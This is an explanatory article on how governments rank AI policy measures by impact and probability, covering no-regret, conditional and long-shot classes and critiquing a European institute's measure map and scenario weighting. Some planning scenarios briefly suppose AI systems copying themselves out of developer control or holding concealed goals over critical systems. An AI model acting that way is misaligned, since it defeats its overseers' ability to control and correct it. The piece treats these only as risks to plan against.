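# Ranking AI policy measures by impact and probability: no-regret, conditional and low-probability measures

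## What the method is and where it comes from

Ranking AI policy measures by impact and probability is a method for choosing among more proposals than a government or institute can carry out. A measure is a specific action by a named actor, such as a law, a programme, a new institution or an emergency plan. Planners rate each measure on how much good it could do and how likely it is to matter, then place it on a map with impact on one axis and probability on the other. They use the map to decide which measures to take now, which to prepare and hold back, and which to treat as gambles.

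In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) list 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI emergency, such as containing a deployed model or organising joint action with other states. They had time to rate 13 of them. They expect any broad set of scenarios for how AI might develop to produce a list "well beyond realistic resource constraints".

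Several groups have tried to shorten such lists. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, ran a workshop that combined four scenarios for 2030 with probability forecasts to find the policies that would most reduce the danger from misaligned AI. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* discusses which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new AI risk materialises. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) contains a full map of this kind for Europe.

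Three classes of measure recur in this work. A no-regret measure is worth taking in every scenario considered. A conditional measure is worth taking only in some scenarios, so planners prepare it now and carry it out if a trigger occurs, meaning an observable event they agreed on in advance. A low-probability measure, or long shot, would do a great deal of good if it worked, but it probably won't. All three ideas are older than AI policy, and each still has some problems from its earlier uses.

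### No regrets in climate policy

Climate policy in the 1990s posed a similar problem. Nobody could say how much damage warming would do, and the costs of preventing it would come long before the benefits. The IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments, defined "no regrets" measures in a footnote to its 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change. These are measures whose benefits other than slowing climate change, such as lower energy costs and less local pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society. The footnote also calls them "measures worth doing anyway".

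The definition leaves the disputed quantity out of the sum. Suppose an insulation programme costs 100 and saves 110 in fuel. It passes the test, and people who disagree about the climate can both vote for it. A sea wall that costs 100 and saves 500 only if the sea rises fails the test, though it may still be an excellent investment. The IPCC said more generally that the risk of net damage, aversion to risk and the precautionary principle all gave reasons to go beyond no-regret measures.

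The IPCC reported agreement that energy efficiency could rise by perhaps 10 to 30% above its baseline trend over two to three decades, at zero or negative net cost. Economists object that if such savings were real, someone would already have taken them. The IPCC's Third Assessment Report (2001) traced the disagreement to a starting assumption. Studies that build up from particular technologies mostly assume that the economy wastes resources to begin with, so a policy can cut emissions and save money together, whereas studies that model the economy from the top down assume that it is already efficient, which leaves no free savings to find. The 1995 summary had already accepted that no-regrets potential depends on substantial market or institutional imperfections, and on whether policy can remove them cheaply.

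If an AI measure called no-regret is so plainly worth doing, something must be stopping people from doing it, and that obstacle may stop them next year as well.

Climate adaptation planners adopted the term and used it more loosely. Hallegatte (2009), in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change*, listed no-regret strategies first among five methods for investing when climate models disagree, and described them as strategies that "yield benefits even in absence of climate change". The other four methods are to favour reversible options, buy safety margins, prefer "soft" adaptation such as planning and institutions, and shorten the time horizon of decisions. Slides by Hallegatte (2010), in *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*, give better building norms as an example of a no-regret strategy, restrictive land-use plans as a reversible option, larger drains in Copenhagen as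 a cheap safety margin, and early warning and insurance as the soft alternative to sea walls.

One of the slides considers how Paris should prepare for climate change. By the later part of the century the city may have a climate like that of Bordeaux or one like that of Córdoba, and the planner won't learn which until 2025. Modest preparation, with air conditioning for vulnerable people, suits the Bordeaux outcome. If the Córdoba outcome occurs instead, Paris faces large impacts, expensive retrofitting and an urban layout that is wrong for its climate and hard to change. Thorough preparation, with changes to buildings and streets from 2010, limits the damage in the Córdoba case but wastes fifteen years of investment in the Bordeaux case. Neither course is no-regret in the strict sense, but they differ in how badly they can fail, and a label leaves out that difference.

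This loosening matters because a measure can "yield benefits" in every scenario and still cost more than it returns. Hallegatte's slides ask for benefits only in "most" climate scenarios. Some AI authors go further and call a measure no-regret if the world will need it in every scenario, without mentioning cost. The 1995 definition is harder to satisfy but more useful, since a planner with a fixed budget has to know what a measure returns on its cost. Even a good measure may never happen. Hallegatte asked why cities such as Mumbai had neglected options that looked free, and suggested faults in capital markets, the weak political position of the people who would benefit, and institutions that do not work together.

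### Bets and options in business strategy

Business strategists reached a similar division in a different way. In *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, the McKinsey consultants Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie (1997) wrote for executives who must commit money before they know how a market will develop. They thought managers in this position tended to err by either forcing an unknowable future into a single cash-flow forecast or giving up on analysis and following their instincts.

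Their alternative was a portfolio of three kinds of move. Big bets are large commitments, such as acquisitions, that bring large gains in some scenarios and large losses in others. Options are small initial investments, such as a pilot trial or a licence on an unproven technology, that let a company expand later or drop the idea. No-regrets moves pay off whatever happens. The usual examples are cutting costs and gathering intelligence about competitors, though a shorter version of *Strategy under uncertainty* (2000) adds that building capacity or entering a market can also qualify.

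Conditional measures derive from the idea of options. Courtney and colleagues describe a telecommunications company that had to decide in the early 1990s whether to invest $1 billion in broadband cable. The decision depended on demand for interactive television, which did not yet exist, so market research could not settle it. Small network trials would give the company information and a good position from which to expand. A government gets a similar option when it drafts an emergency law and trains the people who would apply it, but goes no further. It spends a small, certain amount now so that it can act quickly later. The article also describes the use of triggers. Microsoft launched its MSN service as a closed network, tracked the growth in MSN and internet subscribers, and rebuilt the service around the internet once it was clear that open networks would win.

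Big bets match long shots less closely. A big bet has a large stake and a wide spread of possible results, but its chance of success may be quite good. A long shot can be very cheap, such as having two researchers study an unlikely danger. A planner who treats big bets and long shots as the same will be too timid about cheap long shots and perhaps too relaxed about expensive measures that will probably work.

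The article also sorts uncertainty into four levels. At the lowest, one forecast is good enough to act on. The second level has a few distinct outcomes, the third has a continuous range with no natural scenarios, and the fourth is "true ambiguity", in which nobody can even state the range. The consultants remark that at the lowest level a sound strategy consists of no-regrets moves by definition. Only one future is considered, so a move that is beneficial in that future is beneficial in all the futures considered. A measure's class therefore depends on the set of scenarios as well as on the measure itself. Adding a scenario can remove measures from the no-regret class but can never add one, so a list of no-regret measures may be long only because too few scenarios were considered.

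### Risk registers rank dangers

A national risk register, a government's published list of the emergencies it thinks it may face, uses two similar axes. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of an internal security assessment. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials place its 95 risks on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact. The likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Officials estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Impact ranges from minor to catastrophic and covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy and essential services. For each risk, officials rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst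 plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They rate a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5–25%.

AI itself does not appear on the grid. The guide treats AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and officials assess chronic risks by a separate method. But they must show how AI aggravates the acute events on the grid, such as cyber attacks.

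Planners use an impact-and-probability map to rank responses, and they cannot derive that ranking from the ranking of dangers in a risk register. Mengesha and colleagues give an example in which officials identified roughly the right danger but prepared the wrong measures. Pandemic influenza stood at the top of the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it had not allowed for transmission by people without symptoms, which was characteristic of COVID-19, and the response to that pandemic failed. One response may also serve many dangers, none of which ranks high. According to the register guide, the government keeps stockpiles and expert response teams for consequences that many risks share. Britain now also tests its responses directly in a National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 of them in 2026.

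### Need, adoption and effect

On a register, probability has a fairly clear meaning, which is the chance that an event happens within a stated time. The word can mean at least three things when applied to a measure, such as a law that lets a government order a cloud company to shut down an AI model that has copied itself out of its developer's control, a situation that Mengesha and colleagues describe.

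The probability of need is the chance that the measure turns out to be necessary, which here means that a model escapes in this way. The probability of adoption is the chance that the responsible body takes the measure by a given date, which for this law means that parliament passes it before, say, the end of 2028. The probability of effect is the chance that the measure works once parliament has passed it and the need has arisen. For this law to work, the order has to reach the right company in time, and the model must not have moved to a country where the order has no force.

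These questions call for different experts. An AI researcher may have a view on the first, a parliamentary clerk on the second and a data-centre engineer on the third. Someone who asks all three for "the probability" of the measure will get answers to different questions. The appliedAI Institute, for example, uses "probability" only to mean how likely a measure is to be needed.

Planners can combine the three with an expected value, the sum of a measure's possible results, each multiplied by its probability:

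Expected net benefit = P(need) × P(adoption given need) × P(effect given need and adoption) × impact − expected cost

Impact means how much good the measure does, compared with not taking it, if all three conditions hold. A rater who lowers the impact score because parliament will probably reject the law counts that doubt twice, since the probability score already includes it.

The word "given" matters in the formula because the probabilities depend on one another. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that the shutdown law will be needed and a 0.2 probability overall that parliament will pass it. Multiplying the two gives 0.08. But the warning signs that precede an escape would also alarm members of parliament, so the probability that they pass the law if it is needed might be 0.4. The correct product would then be 0.16. Dependence can also lower the result, since a law passed in a panic may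 work less well than one that officials had more time to draft.

Expected cost, by contrast, depends on the overall chance that a government adopts the measure, because the government pays for an adopted measure whether or not the need for it arises. The planner then adds the cost of preparing or arguing for the measure, which is spent even if the measure is never adopted.

Suppose the world is certain to need a measure that has a 0.2 chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 0.3 chance of working. The chance that it does any good is 1.0 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. On a map that shows only need, it would still be at the high end of the probability axis. The table compares it with two other measures, using invented numbers for all three. Each would cost 10 units if adopted, and the overall chances of adoption are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C.

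| Measure | Need | Adoption given need | Effect given both | Chance of doing good | Impact | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, certain to be needed | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B, conditional | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 100 | 16.8 | 5 | 11.8 |
| C, long shot | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The order is A, B, C by need alone, but B, C, A by expected net benefit, so A, which looked safest, comes last. That is no reason to abandon A. It is weak on adoption and effect, and a better draft or a broader coalition could raise its value a good deal. B, by contrast, would be useful more often only if the emergencies it addresses became more common, which nobody should want.

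This arithmetic needs numbers, and people often cannot agree on them for advanced AI, a problem specialists call deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* and the DMDU Society, an association of researchers and practitioners, define it in nearly the same way, as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences, what probabilities to use, or how to value the results. Mengesha and colleagues place AI in this category because expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude, and they decline to weight their scenarios by probability.

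Even then, separating the three probabilities helps, because the fiercest arguments about AI are over need. The product of the probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them. Suppose people who otherwise disagree accept that a measure has at most a 0.2 chance of being adopted if it is needed, and at most a 0.3 chance of then working. They must then also accept that it has at most a 0.06 chance of doing good, whatever they believe about timelines.

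## A published example: the appliedAI Institute's map of 33 measures

In March 2026 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit that trains professionals in the use of AI, published *Preparing for the Age of AI* to help European decision-makers plan for the next 36 months. The paper moves from scenarios to impacts to measures, and gives enough detail for readers to trace a measure's rating back to the assumption behind it. It also contains some errors that anyone using the map should correct first.

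### Three speeds of progress

The institute's three scenarios, which it calls projections, differ only in how fast AI improves. In the plateau scenario (weighted 5%), systems become somewhat cheaper and more reliable, and most change comes from organisations adopting what already exists. In the continued-pace scenario (50%), progress continues at about its recent rate, and AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, handle whole workflows under moderate supervision. In the accelerated scenario (45%), AI does a substantial share of AI research, so each gain speeds up the next, and people set goals for the systems but no longer check each task. The projections stop at 36 months because the institute thinks uncertainty beyond that point is too great for this kind of planning to be useful.

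Regulation, public reaction and international politics affect what happens within a scenario but do not distinguish one scenario from another. This keeps the exercise manageable, but a map built on speed alone cannot show how a measure would fare under different political conditions. The think tank CFG, by contrast, tested twenty policy options for Europe on five scenarios, including an arms race between the United States and China and a turn to diplomacy. An international safety agreement might do well in one of those two and badly in the other.

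To set the weights, the institute assessed four technical drivers: new model designs and training methods, the reliability of agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. It combined them by "structured judgment" rather than a formula. It counted the drivers roughly equally, but treated the automation of research as the factor most likely to decide between the two faster scenarios. Its evidence, from February 2026, included Anthropic's report that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code, and a rise from 12% to 73% in the best score on OSWorld, a test in which an AI operates an ordinary computer.

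### From impacts to scores

The institute then describes how each scenario would affect ten areas: the labour market, public finance, industry, start-ups, science, security, the digital public sphere, health, education and local institutions. In most, the problems grow as AI speeds up. Public finance, for example, goes from "manageable" in the plateau to "significant stress" and then "potential crisis". Health is the exception, since the institute expects faster AI to bring larger benefits there if governments manage it well.

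Every measure has to address at least one of these impacts. Several address the threat to revenue from taxes on labour. The institute wants governments to work out how to tax the value that AI agents create, whichever scenario occurs. It also wants them to prepare emergency fiscal measures and to simulate new social systems, such as forms of universal basic income, but considers these two steps necessary mainly in the accelerated scenario.

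Each measure has three scores. Impact potential is low, medium, high or extreme. Probability is the likelihood that the measure will be needed. Time criticality is how urgently someone must act within the 36 months.

A measure's probability score is the total weight of the scenarios in which the institute thinks it is needed. The institute calls a measure no-regret if it is needed in all three scenarios, and gives it a probability of 1. A measure needed only in the two faster scenarios gets 0.95, the sum of their weights (0.50 and 0.45), and one needed only in the accelerated scenario gets 0.45. The score involves no other judgement about the measure itself, and only three scores are possible.

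### The matrix

The institute plots these probabilities against impact in a matrix. In the top row, at probability 1, it rates the impact of five measures as extreme: a shared European vision of human life in the age of AI, faster public procurement, "moonshots" for new AI architectures, support for promising start-ups, and systems to detect and counter mass digital manipulation. The measures it rates high include government centres of AI expertise, mandatory monitoring of AI capabilities and a verifiable digital identity. Those it rates medium include a two-year government action plan, a platform for reskilling workers and new forms of assessment in education.

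The 95% row has three measures with extreme impact: an early warning system for technological leaps, preparation for cyberattacks by AI agents, and test environments in which health care, education and other sectors start afresh with AI. More European computing capacity and fast-track rules for AI in health care are rated high. International coordination on AI safety and governance is the only measure in this row rated medium.

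The 45% row contains contingency plans for severe job losses, emergency fiscal measures, mechanisms for rapid intervention after a sudden advance in AI, and a separate, verified "economic internet" for strategically important organisations. The institute rates the economic internet below the other three.

The appliedAI Institute's web version lists all the measures by time criticality, which the matrix does not include, and this produces a different order. The rapid intervention mechanisms come thirteenth, ahead of ten no-regret measures, although they are in the matrix's lowest probability row. That seems sensible, since a government has to build such a mechanism before the event that calls for it.

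The medium rating for international coordination is harder to understand. The institute links this measure to security and to "all categories" of impact, and says its purpose is to prevent a race to the bottom between jurisdictions. It also expects severe, systemic security risks in the accelerated scenario. One would therefore expect coordination to rate at least as high as test environments for AI in schools and hospitals. It rates lower, and the inventory gives no reason. Perhaps the raters doubted that governments would agree, or that Europe could make much difference. Both doubts are reasonable, but they belong in the probabilities of adoption and effect.

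### Only need has a probability

The institute gives no probability that anyone will adopt a measure or that the measure will work. For example, it rates the expansion of European computing capacity at 95%, but it also reports that data centres usually take two to four years from decision to operation, and that most projects announced now will open near the end of the 36 months or later. Europe may well need the capacity and still get little of it in time. Large public IT purchases often take 12 to 24 months, which lowers the chance that any measure depending on one will be in place when it is needed.

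According to a note in the web version, the institute also scores feasibility, meaning implementation within 36 months, and strength of evidence. But the list shows only each measure's class and urgency rank, and the institute asks readers whether the measures are feasible.

The matrix also has no column for cost. Contingency plans for job losses might take a small team of officials a year to write, while the computing measure calls for a "strategic massive expansion" of data centres and energy supply. Because the matrix doesn't show this difference, a finance ministry could not use it to decide what to buy with a given sum.

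Even as an estimate of need, the score is rougher than it looks. The institute states that its scenarios describe "capability trajectories, not outcomes", and it assigns no probabilities to individual impacts. Yet it gives the contingency plans for severe job losses a 45% probability of need, which is simply the probability of the accelerated scenario. Fast progress need not cause severe job losses within three years, and slower progress might cause them anyway. Suppose the chance of severe losses is 0.5 in the accelerated scenario, 0.1 at continued pace and zero in a plateau. Then the probability of need is:

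0.45 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.275

These conditional chances are invented, but the calculation requires some such numbers. The institute has in effect set the first to 1 and the second to 0. That is close enough for some measures. An early warning system has to exist before anyone knows whether the danger will come, so fast progress alone arguably creates the need for it. But for a plan that officials would carry out only after mass redundancies, the difference between 0.45 and 0.275 is considerable.

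The gap between the top two rows, however, is very small. It comes entirely from the 5% weight on the plateau, which multiplies a measure's impact by 0.95 instead of 1. A one-step error in the impact rating would probably matter much more. A reader who sees twenty measures in one colour and eight in another may take the division more seriously than a 5% difference justifies, even if the twenty deserve to be called no-regret.

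Even the bottom row deals with fairly likely events. An event with a 45% chance would fall in the highest band of likelihood on the British risk register. The map has no place for a cheap precaution against something with a 1% chance of happening, however bad that would be. The only unlikely event on it is the plateau, and none of the 33 measures is meant for the plateau alone. One such measure could be for a government that pays for new data centres to write its contracts so that it can stop building if progress stalls.

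### Large problems make large scores

The impact score has a different weakness. The institute defines impact potential as the "scale and severity of the impact addressed", so the score ranks problems by size, as a risk register does. A planner needs to know how much of the problem each measure would remove. Under this definition, a website with advice on deepfakes and a well-staffed election-protection agency could both score extreme, because both address mass manipulation.

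This may be why the ratings are so high. The definition allows for low impact, but no measure gets that rating, and the institute's chart of impact against urgency starts at medium. Of the 28 measures in the top two rows of the matrix, 21 are rated high or extreme. The institute derived its measures from serious problems, so they naturally all address such problems. It probably also dropped some weak ideas. Listing those with a low rating would have shown readers what it had rejected and given them something to compare the medium ratings with.

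The impact scores show little sign that the institute favours its own projects. It names itself as a suggested owner of several measures and plans to lead five. All five are in the no-regret class, but it rates only one of them high impact. It rates three medium and leaves the fifth out of the matrix.

### Three different totals

That fifth measure is NR-20, help for small and medium-sized firms in adopting AI. Its omission seems accidental, because it appears in the inventory and in the chart of impact against urgency. The matrix puts another measure, PC-13 (the simulation of new social systems), in the wrong row, at 95% probability, while the inventory and the web version both give 45%. The executive summary has yet another set of totals.

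| Class | Executive summary | Matrix | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret (probability 1) | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Needed in the two faster scenarios (95%) | no separate figure | 9 | 8 |
| Needed in the accelerated scenario only (45%) | no separate figure | 4 | 5 |
| Both conditional classes | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| All measures | 31 | 32 | 33 |

The inventory is the most reliable version because it gives the basis for each probability and its totals match the web list. Some of the discrepancies probably come from earlier drafts. Several entries still use the labels S2 and S3 for scenarios that the rest of the document calls P2 and P3. The summary mentions five fields of work for the institute, but the later chapter describes four. The institute defines time criticality on a scale from low to high, but the chart uses a scale from medium to "immediate".

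Most of these slips are harmless, but the misplaced measure would lead anyone who multiplies impact by probability straight from the matrix to give the simulation of social systems more than twice its correct value. Checking every measure in the inventory against the matrix takes about ten minutes and is worth doing before quoting any ranking.

### Weights that nobody outside has tested

The scenario weights deserve more attention than the tables because every conditional probability depends on them. The institute calls them point estimates that reflect its "current best judgment", but does not report how many people contributed or how much they disagreed. It planned an expert panel with members from AI research, industry, economics, security and other fields, but in the March document the section on the panel reads "To be included in the future". The same chapter lists the panel's approval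 as one of the safeguards for significant updates. The institute's own experts supervise the web version. They last reviewed it on 6 August 2026 and left the weights at 5, 50 and 45. The institute also has rules for revising the weights after a breakthrough or a serious accident.

Its main argument for the 5% is that a plateau would require all four drivers to stall at once. This would be a very strong argument if the drivers were independent, since four drivers that each had a one-in-three chance of stalling would all stall only about once in 81 cases. But the institute also explains that the drivers depend on one another. Better agents speed up research, for example, and research produces better agents. It expects that in a plateau a constraint in one area would hold back the rest. All four drivers are therefore more likely to stall at once than they would be if they were independent. The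 institute also accepts that an outside shock, such as a geopolitical crisis or a resource shortage, could cause a joint stall.

None of this shows that the 5% weight for a plateau is too low, and given how fast AI has been improving, it may well be too high. Changing it to 1% or 10% would only move the middle row to 99% or 90%. The split between the two faster scenarios matters more and has weaker support. The 45% for acceleration is based partly on predictions by the heads of AI companies and partly on the expectation that AI-written code will lead to faster research. The institute describes this feedback as "materialising" but says it is unclear whether it will compound. Somebody could accept all the same evidence and put acceleration at 25% or 75%, which would move all five measures in the bottom row together.

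### Rewriting the moonshots entry

One of the five measures at the top of the matrix, "Moonshots for next-generation AI architectures from Europe", is too vague to rate, and better weights would not fix that. The entry lists EU institutions, research institutions and national governments as owners. Its evidence is that the EU controls about 5% of the world's high-end AI computing power and depends on foreign models. The intended effect is to develop European capacity, reduce that dependence and pursue "paradigm-shifting research". The entry gives no budget, deadline or test of success, so it could describe a €5 million research grant or a €50 billion laboratory. Two raters who both rated it "extreme" might have had entirely different programmes in mind.

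Long lists of measures often have short entries, and the details can go elsewhere as long as they exist before anybody assigns a score. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), for example, lists its recommendations in one part and puts the implementation details in another.

On 17 July 2026 SPRIND (2026), the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, announced the ten teams in its €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge. Each team had to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement in something essential, such as data efficiency or energy use. Each receives up to €3 million in the first stage, which lasts until February 2027. A jury then selects up to six teams for another €8 million each, and later up to three for a further €15.5 million each. The maximum awards add up to €124.5 million, and the competition ends in autumn 2028. SPRIND's stated goal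 in its *Next Frontier AI* call is to have three European labs that can compete internationally, and it excludes projects that only refine existing designs.

Germany has already adopted this programme, so a planner would now be rating what to do next. In the table, the original entry becomes a proposal for a second round, which is one possible next step. The proposal is invented, but its size and structure come from the first round.

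| Question | Original entry | Rewritten measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | EU institutions, research institutions, national governments | The German federal government, through SPRIND |
| What do they do? | "Moonshots" for new AI architectures | Fund a second three-stage competition for up to ten European teams, each aiming at a tenfold improvement |
| By when? | Within the general 36-month horizon | Commit the money by 31 December 2027 and make the last awards by the end of 2029 |
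| At what cost? | No figure | €125 million, plus administration |
| What counts as success? | More European capacity, less dependence | By the end of 2030, an independent test confirms a tenfold gain by at least one team that is still based in Europe |
| Compared with what? | No comparison | The first round ends in autumn 2028, no second round follows, and new teams rely on private investors |

Each probability now corresponds to a question that somebody can answer. A budget official can estimate the chance that the government commits €125 million by the end of 2027. An AI researcher can estimate the chance that one team in ten achieves a confirmed tenfold gain, and can improve the estimate after the jury reviews the first teams in February 2027. Need still has to be defined, perhaps as European firms losing access to the best foreign models or getting them only on much worse terms. Under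 that definition, its probability is certainly below 1. The original score of 1 was for the much broader claim that Europe will want its own AI research whatever happens.

Another problem is that most of the benefit of a second round would come after March 2029, when the institute's 36-month horizon ends. Unless the planner extends the horizon for this measure, it will get almost no credit for what it is meant to achieve.

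The comparison in the last row may affect the rating most. According to SPRIND, three young European AI companies had recently raised more than $2.7 billion in total from private investors. If the best teams in a second round could do the same, the programme would mainly replace private funding, and its impact would be much smaller than its results suggested. But if investors avoid untested approaches, some labs might not exist without public money. A planner could investigate this by finding out what happened to the teams rejected from the first round.

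The rewritten measure is much narrower than the original, and some readers will object that €125 million is far too little for a moonshot. SPRIND's investment adviser, Johannes Otterbach, calls the sum "a launchpad, not the endgame", and the agency plans to help the three winners raise €1 billion each. A planner who shares this objection can write a second version in which governments supply part of that funding, and rate it separately, with its own cost and chance of adoption.

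## Choosing scenarios and deciding whether to weight them

A planner building a new map has to choose scenarios, as the appliedAI Institute did, and then decide whether to weight them. Many specialists think weighting is a mistake.

The choice of scenarios affects the result even before anyone weights them. In the 2000s the US government used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out which capabilities it needed for emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards that threat. If a planner scores each measure by the share of scenarios in which it helps, a measure useful only against terrorism can score 12 out of 15, or 0.8, while one useful only in the other three scenarios can score at most 0.2. The first can look four times as good even if the other three emergencies happen far more often. The government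 also kept the same scenarios long after the threats had changed.

### A few drivers or many combinations

The simplest method is to pick the two uncertainties that seem to matter most, draw them as axes and describe the future in each of the four corners. Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues did this for the Dutch intelligence service and the Dutch digital infrastructure authority in *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025). Their axes were how much access the Netherlands and the EU would have to advanced AI and how widespread AI would become. They added the availability of open-source models as a third dimension and wrote up the three scenarios that differed most from the present.

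Four corners are easy to discuss in a workshop, but two of the team's decisions limited what the exercise could show. They dropped the corner closest to the status quo, so the exercise could not show the value of measures that pay off only if little changes. They also excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they loosely define as AI at least as intelligent and adaptable as humans across most tasks. A plan for controlling such systems therefore could not have scored well, even if the Netherlands needs one.

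The alternative is to declare a longer list of axes and go through the combinations systematically. Each extra axis with two ends doubles the number of combinations, so five axes give 32 and six give 64. Mengesha and colleagues keep the number down by choosing three axes for each of four kinds of crisis. For loss of control over AI, they ask whether a few actors or many have the dangerous capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. This gives eight slots, and they look for a scenario to fill each one, aiming for variety rather than likelihood. Empty slots make gaps easier to notice than they would be in a brainstormed list. The method still depends on the team's choice of axes, and when several scenarios fit a slot, they take the most severe one. They accept that another team would have defined the range of scenarios differently, but critics can see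 which axes they used and propose others.

### The UK government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, is an official set of scenarios built from stated uncertainties. The office made its first version in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

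For the 2026 version, the office made labour displacement a separate uncertainty and rewrote all the scenarios. The six uncertainties are now capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, each rated from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles | Defences contain most harms |
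| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Considerable losses | Widespread misuse as attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles | International standards keep systems mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Large losses among cognitive workers | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with concealed goals control critical systems |

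The office deliberately left UK government action out of the scenarios. If a scenario already included a good official response, using it to test that response would be circular. Officials are meant to ask of each scenario, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" They then work out how their policy would perform and what they would have to change. For example, a retraining scheme might work well in Slow Burn, where most people who lose their jobs are junior staff in a few sectors. In Transformation Economy, it might run out of money and jobs to retrain people for.

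Take-Off is the only scenario in the set with the fastest progress, and in it AI systems also escape human control and the United States and China are in an arms race. If a measure does well only in Take-Off, the planner can't tell which of these three conditions makes it necessary. A department could write a scenario in which AI advances as quickly but behaves as its developers intend, since the office encourages policy teams to develop more specific versions for their own areas.

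The Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely the scenarios are. It also says they are not mutually exclusive, since the future may mix elements of several or move from one to another. This is realistic, but it means we can't simply give the five scenarios probabilities that add up to one. The three levels of capability are easier to weight, because the most advanced AI can be at only one of them on a given date.

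### The case against weights

Opponents of weighting object to what they call "predict, then act", in which a government ranks dangers as a risk register does and prepares for the highest-ranked ones. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this fails for AI because experts disagree too much about when advanced AI will arrive, and because official methods leave out the dangers that governments know least about. They say the British national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead and risks with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. Either rule can exclude an unfamiliar danger from AI. Mengesha and colleagues add that even the most likely scenario will probably not arrive in the form that planners expected.

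Their main example is Britain's influenza plans, which did not account for symptomless spread. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and giving more attention to how risks affect one another. But the example is a better argument for more scenarios than for refusing to weight them. Officials were right to expect a pandemic, but they prepared for only one version of it. If they had considered several versions and given symptomless spread even a one-in-five chance, the weights would have helped justify paying for mass testing.

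Mengesha's team follows the tradition of robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in a 2003 RAND study. Planners reverse the usual order of work by starting with a proposed measure, then running it through many scenarios to find the conditions in which it fails. They change the measure or add another to address the weakness, then test again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in many futures, even if it is not the best for any one of them. They don't need to agree on probabilities before they start, and they learn from the process which conditions are worth debating.

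Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) give similar advice in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a 4 December post on the OECD's AI policy blog that presents their own view rather than the organisation's. They write that a government may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks without being able to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become. If it waits for conclusive data, it may act too late. They summarise a guide by three researchers, supported by the Montreal AI institute Mila, which recommends making society more resilient by reducing its vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and preserving the ability to adapt. A backup payment system, for instance, would be useful whether a criminal gang or an escaped AI agent had brought down the main one.

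This is sensible but incomplete. The guide warns against focusing *solely* on predicted probabilities and impacts, so it still allows their use. A country also has far more vulnerabilities than it can fix, and officials who choose among them must have some view, even an unspoken one, about which are most likely to matter.

### Equal treatment is also a weighting

Scoring measures by the share of scenarios in which they help gives every scenario the same weight. Mengesha and colleagues concede this about their own method, in which "library composition becomes the implicit weighting". They also report that most of their crisis scenarios fit a world closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn.

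The British set shows how large the effect can be. Two of its scenarios have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off, so weighting the scenarios equally gives slow progress 40%, continued progress 40% and take-off 20%. The appliedAI Institute's weights for its three speeds are 5, 50 and 45%. The two groups use different definitions and dates, so the comparison is rough. Still, a measure needed only in the fastest scenario would have a 20% chance of being needed under the first set of weights and a 45% chance under the second. If the office had included a second take-off scenario, the 20% would have risen to 33% without any new evidence about AI.

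Leaving a scenario out gives it a weight of zero. In 2023 the Government Office for Science and its experts left out 19 of the 32 combinations because they judged them implausible or incoherent, although the office regards likelihood as outside the scope of its current report. Most of those judgements were probably right. In 2026 the office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Balance is a good reason to discuss a scenario in a workshop, but it is not evidence of how likely the scenario is.

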